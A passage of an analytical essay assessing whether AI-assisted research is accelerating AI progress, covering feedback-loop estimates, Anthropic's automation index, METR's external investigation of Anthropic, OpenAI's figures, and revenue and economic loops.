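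Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is probably not yet strong enough to sustain itself. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it describes people's own work, which is only part of research. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over 16 points, those gains would be only 2 to 4 percent per point.

Two of their assumptions could make the loop look weaker than it is. The first is that efficiency triples each year. They also list an estimate of a tenfold yearly gain for the whole process of developing a model. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the threshold would fall to about 7.5 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself. The second assumption is that every point has helped research equally. If the last four points had raised the engineers' productivity from two to four times its old level,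 each would have added 19 percent. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may be a poor guide to the newest models.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might not stay above it, because AI may be able to improve only some parts of the training process. Suppose half the computation used in training comes from steps that AI can make more efficient. Even if AI eliminated all of that computation, the total would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

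They also distinguish the narrow ability that helps improve algorithms from the broad ability that most jobs require. AI progress could accelerate in work with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, while AI became useful for other work much more slowly. The argument from copying depends on digital workers who can do most jobs, so a narrow acceleration would support it only if the discoveries also helped AI with work that is harder to check.

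In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The gap is less than a factor of two using the figures that Cunningham and colleagues take from Anthropic's engineers, and about 3.5 to 7 using METR's survey figures. Much of the disagreement could therefore depend on how far one trusts engineers' estimates of their own productivity.

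### How the developers measure automated research

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. As Raj explains in *AI is now building AI*, the index uses a scale from AL0, where no AI is used, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above.

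Anthropic based the index on internal work records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic rated none of the work as AL5, which would require AI to independently find a problem, develop and test a solution, and put it to use. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic sorted the work into 378 categories and weighted each by the time staff spend on it, but published only the totals.

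These levels don't correspond exactly to capability in Tadepalli's model, and the choice of level greatly affects the result. The table shows the ceiling on research output, as a multiple of what people could do alone, if σ is 0.61 and everything at or above the chosen level counts as automated.

| Level that counts as automated | Share of research | Ceiling on research output |
|---|---|---|
| AL5, no person involved | 0% | 1 time |
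| AL4, AI leads | 26% | 2.2 times |
| AL3, AI collaborates | more than 90% | more than 360 times |

Neither extreme is realistic. People contribute less to AL4 work than they used to, but supervising it still takes some of their time. To estimate the ceiling, outsiders would need to know how many hours of human work remain in each category. The index also can't show whether Anthropic is making faster progress, because Claude may be doing work that never limited the company's progress.

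Earlier measures have similar limits. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* claimed that handing over more work to AI was speeding up the company's development. Cunningham and colleagues report that lines of code merged per engineer per day rose roughly eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but more code doesn't necessarily mean better models. In a comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the models of 2025. That result is more relevant to whether AI can direct research, though a single decision is a small part of running a project.

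OpenAI published its own figures in early September, as Ghaffary mentions in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. It said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and choose what to study. Cunningham and colleagues add that the share of OpenAI's research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. This shows that OpenAI thinks the models are worth the computing they use, but it doesn't measure how much they speed up its research.

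*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by Naam, examines how AI performs on employees' real tasks. Naam reports that at OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Data from Google also show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. He attributes the gap to how benchmark tasks are selected, because tests that a computer can score leave out much of the messiness of real work. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, which he says has released less detail.

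If Naam is right, Tadepalli's capability return is too high, because it relies on METR's trend. With the other inputs unchanged, the return would fall below 1 if the horizon on real research took 15 months or more to double, instead of 131 days. A few months of data from one company can't establish a trend that precisely, but they make it less certain that efficiency, rather than capability, is the main obstacle.

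### A faster pace at Anthropic

Anthropic has promised to take extra precautions once AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In an August 2026 risk report, it said it did not believe its models had reached that point. It then let METR investigate for 11 weeks, with access to staff, internal test scores, and data on training.

In November, METR published an estimate that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times, as Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement). The estimate covers only abilities that are easy to test. METR concluded that extra computing power did not cause the speed-up. Hiring, new data or a breakthrough might have started it, but METR thought these could not explain why it lasted. Its best guess was that AI's contribution to research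 accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up.

Even on METR's central estimates, AI alone may not have doubled the pace of progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this investigation, nevertheless thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold.

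Public models alone don't clearly show a faster trend. Mowshowitz says that someone looking only at those could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. METR also had scores for three more capable models that Anthropic had not released, and these made the faster trend more convincing. But three models is a small sample, and a trend line that steepens once fits a lasting one-off gain about as well as the start of a continuing acceleration. METR would need to see the line steepen again to tell the two apart.

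METR reported no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent progress from speeding up further. However, Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks and most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent figure from the public version, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement for the two points that matter most to the argument. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University policy centre CSET, had already described public evidence on automated research as patchy and almost entirely voluntary. It argued that an intelligence explosion may be hard either to detect in advance or to rule out.

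METR's finding and Naam's can both be true. METR measured how fast scores on checkable tests rise, while Naam looked at the length of tasks AI can finish in ordinary research. If acceleration is narrow in the sense Cunningham and colleagues describe, test scores will rise faster than the ability to do whole projects. Anthropic and OpenAI may also differ.

In an August 2025 METR survey, experts gave a median chance of 20 percent that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and people with a record of accurate forecasting gave 8 percent. After METR's investigation of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project, which produced the AI 2027 scenario, published a revised forecast with shorter timelines. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz gives a substantial chance, though below 50 percent, that AI will be able to fully automate AI research in 2027. He also thinks some people are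 overreacting, and suggests that many of those who changed their minds had ignored what the companies were already saying.

### Revenue, chips and the wider economy

A developer can also pay for faster research by selling access to better models and spending the revenue on chips. Cunningham and colleagues give a formula for the combined strength of all these loops, but leave estimating it to later work. A rough calculation from their figures gives the research loop a strength of about 0.56 if each index point increases research effort by 9 percent. Sustained acceleration requires a strength of 1. If computing makes up two-thirds of research costs and each point raises the developer's budget by about 4 percent, the loops through that budget would bring the combined strength to 1.

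AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If the best models gained 10 to 15 points a year, revenue rose by 8 to 12 percent per point, well above what the formula requires. A developer's progress might therefore already be accelerating in a self-sustaining way, even though its research loop is too weak to sustain this by itself.

That calculation attributes all the growth in revenue to better models, although some of it came from customers who were still learning to use AI. Investors also fund much of the developers' spending, and they could stop. If every developer tried to buy more chips at once, chip prices would rise. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, so even a developer with enough money may have to wait. Most importantly, revenue can't triple every year for long unless the whole economy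 starts to grow much faster.

There is little sign of that so far. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives by Yotzov and colleagues, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected productivity or employment at their firms over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and output by 0.8 percent over the next three years, which implies slightly fewer hours of work. Those gains are close to the ones in the modest scenario of Korinek, Jones and colleagues.

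If the best models gain at least 30 index points in those three years, an extra 0.8 percent of output works out to less than 0.03 percent per point. The loop through the whole economy would then be more than a hundred times weaker than the 4 percent per point that the formula requires. So AI can currently finance its own growth only by taking a larger share of existing spending and investment, and that share has a limit.

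The survey is also limited because executives may not notice small gains and can't report on firms that don't exist yet. Their expectations assume something like the AI they know, so they are weak evidence about a world where digital workers can do whole jobs. Noahpinion, the economics blog that published Naam's estimate of the loop, argues that AI already exceeds people at most mental tasks but that the world looks much the same, apart from a boom in data centres. That is only an impression, but it agrees with the executives' answers.

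Output figures also miss some of the benefit. In experiments, Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked people how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots. The answers implied that chatbots are worth far more to users than they earn for the companies that run them. This extra value matters when measuring how much AI has improved people's lives, but it does little to strengthen the feedback loop, because developers can't buy chips with value that users get for free.
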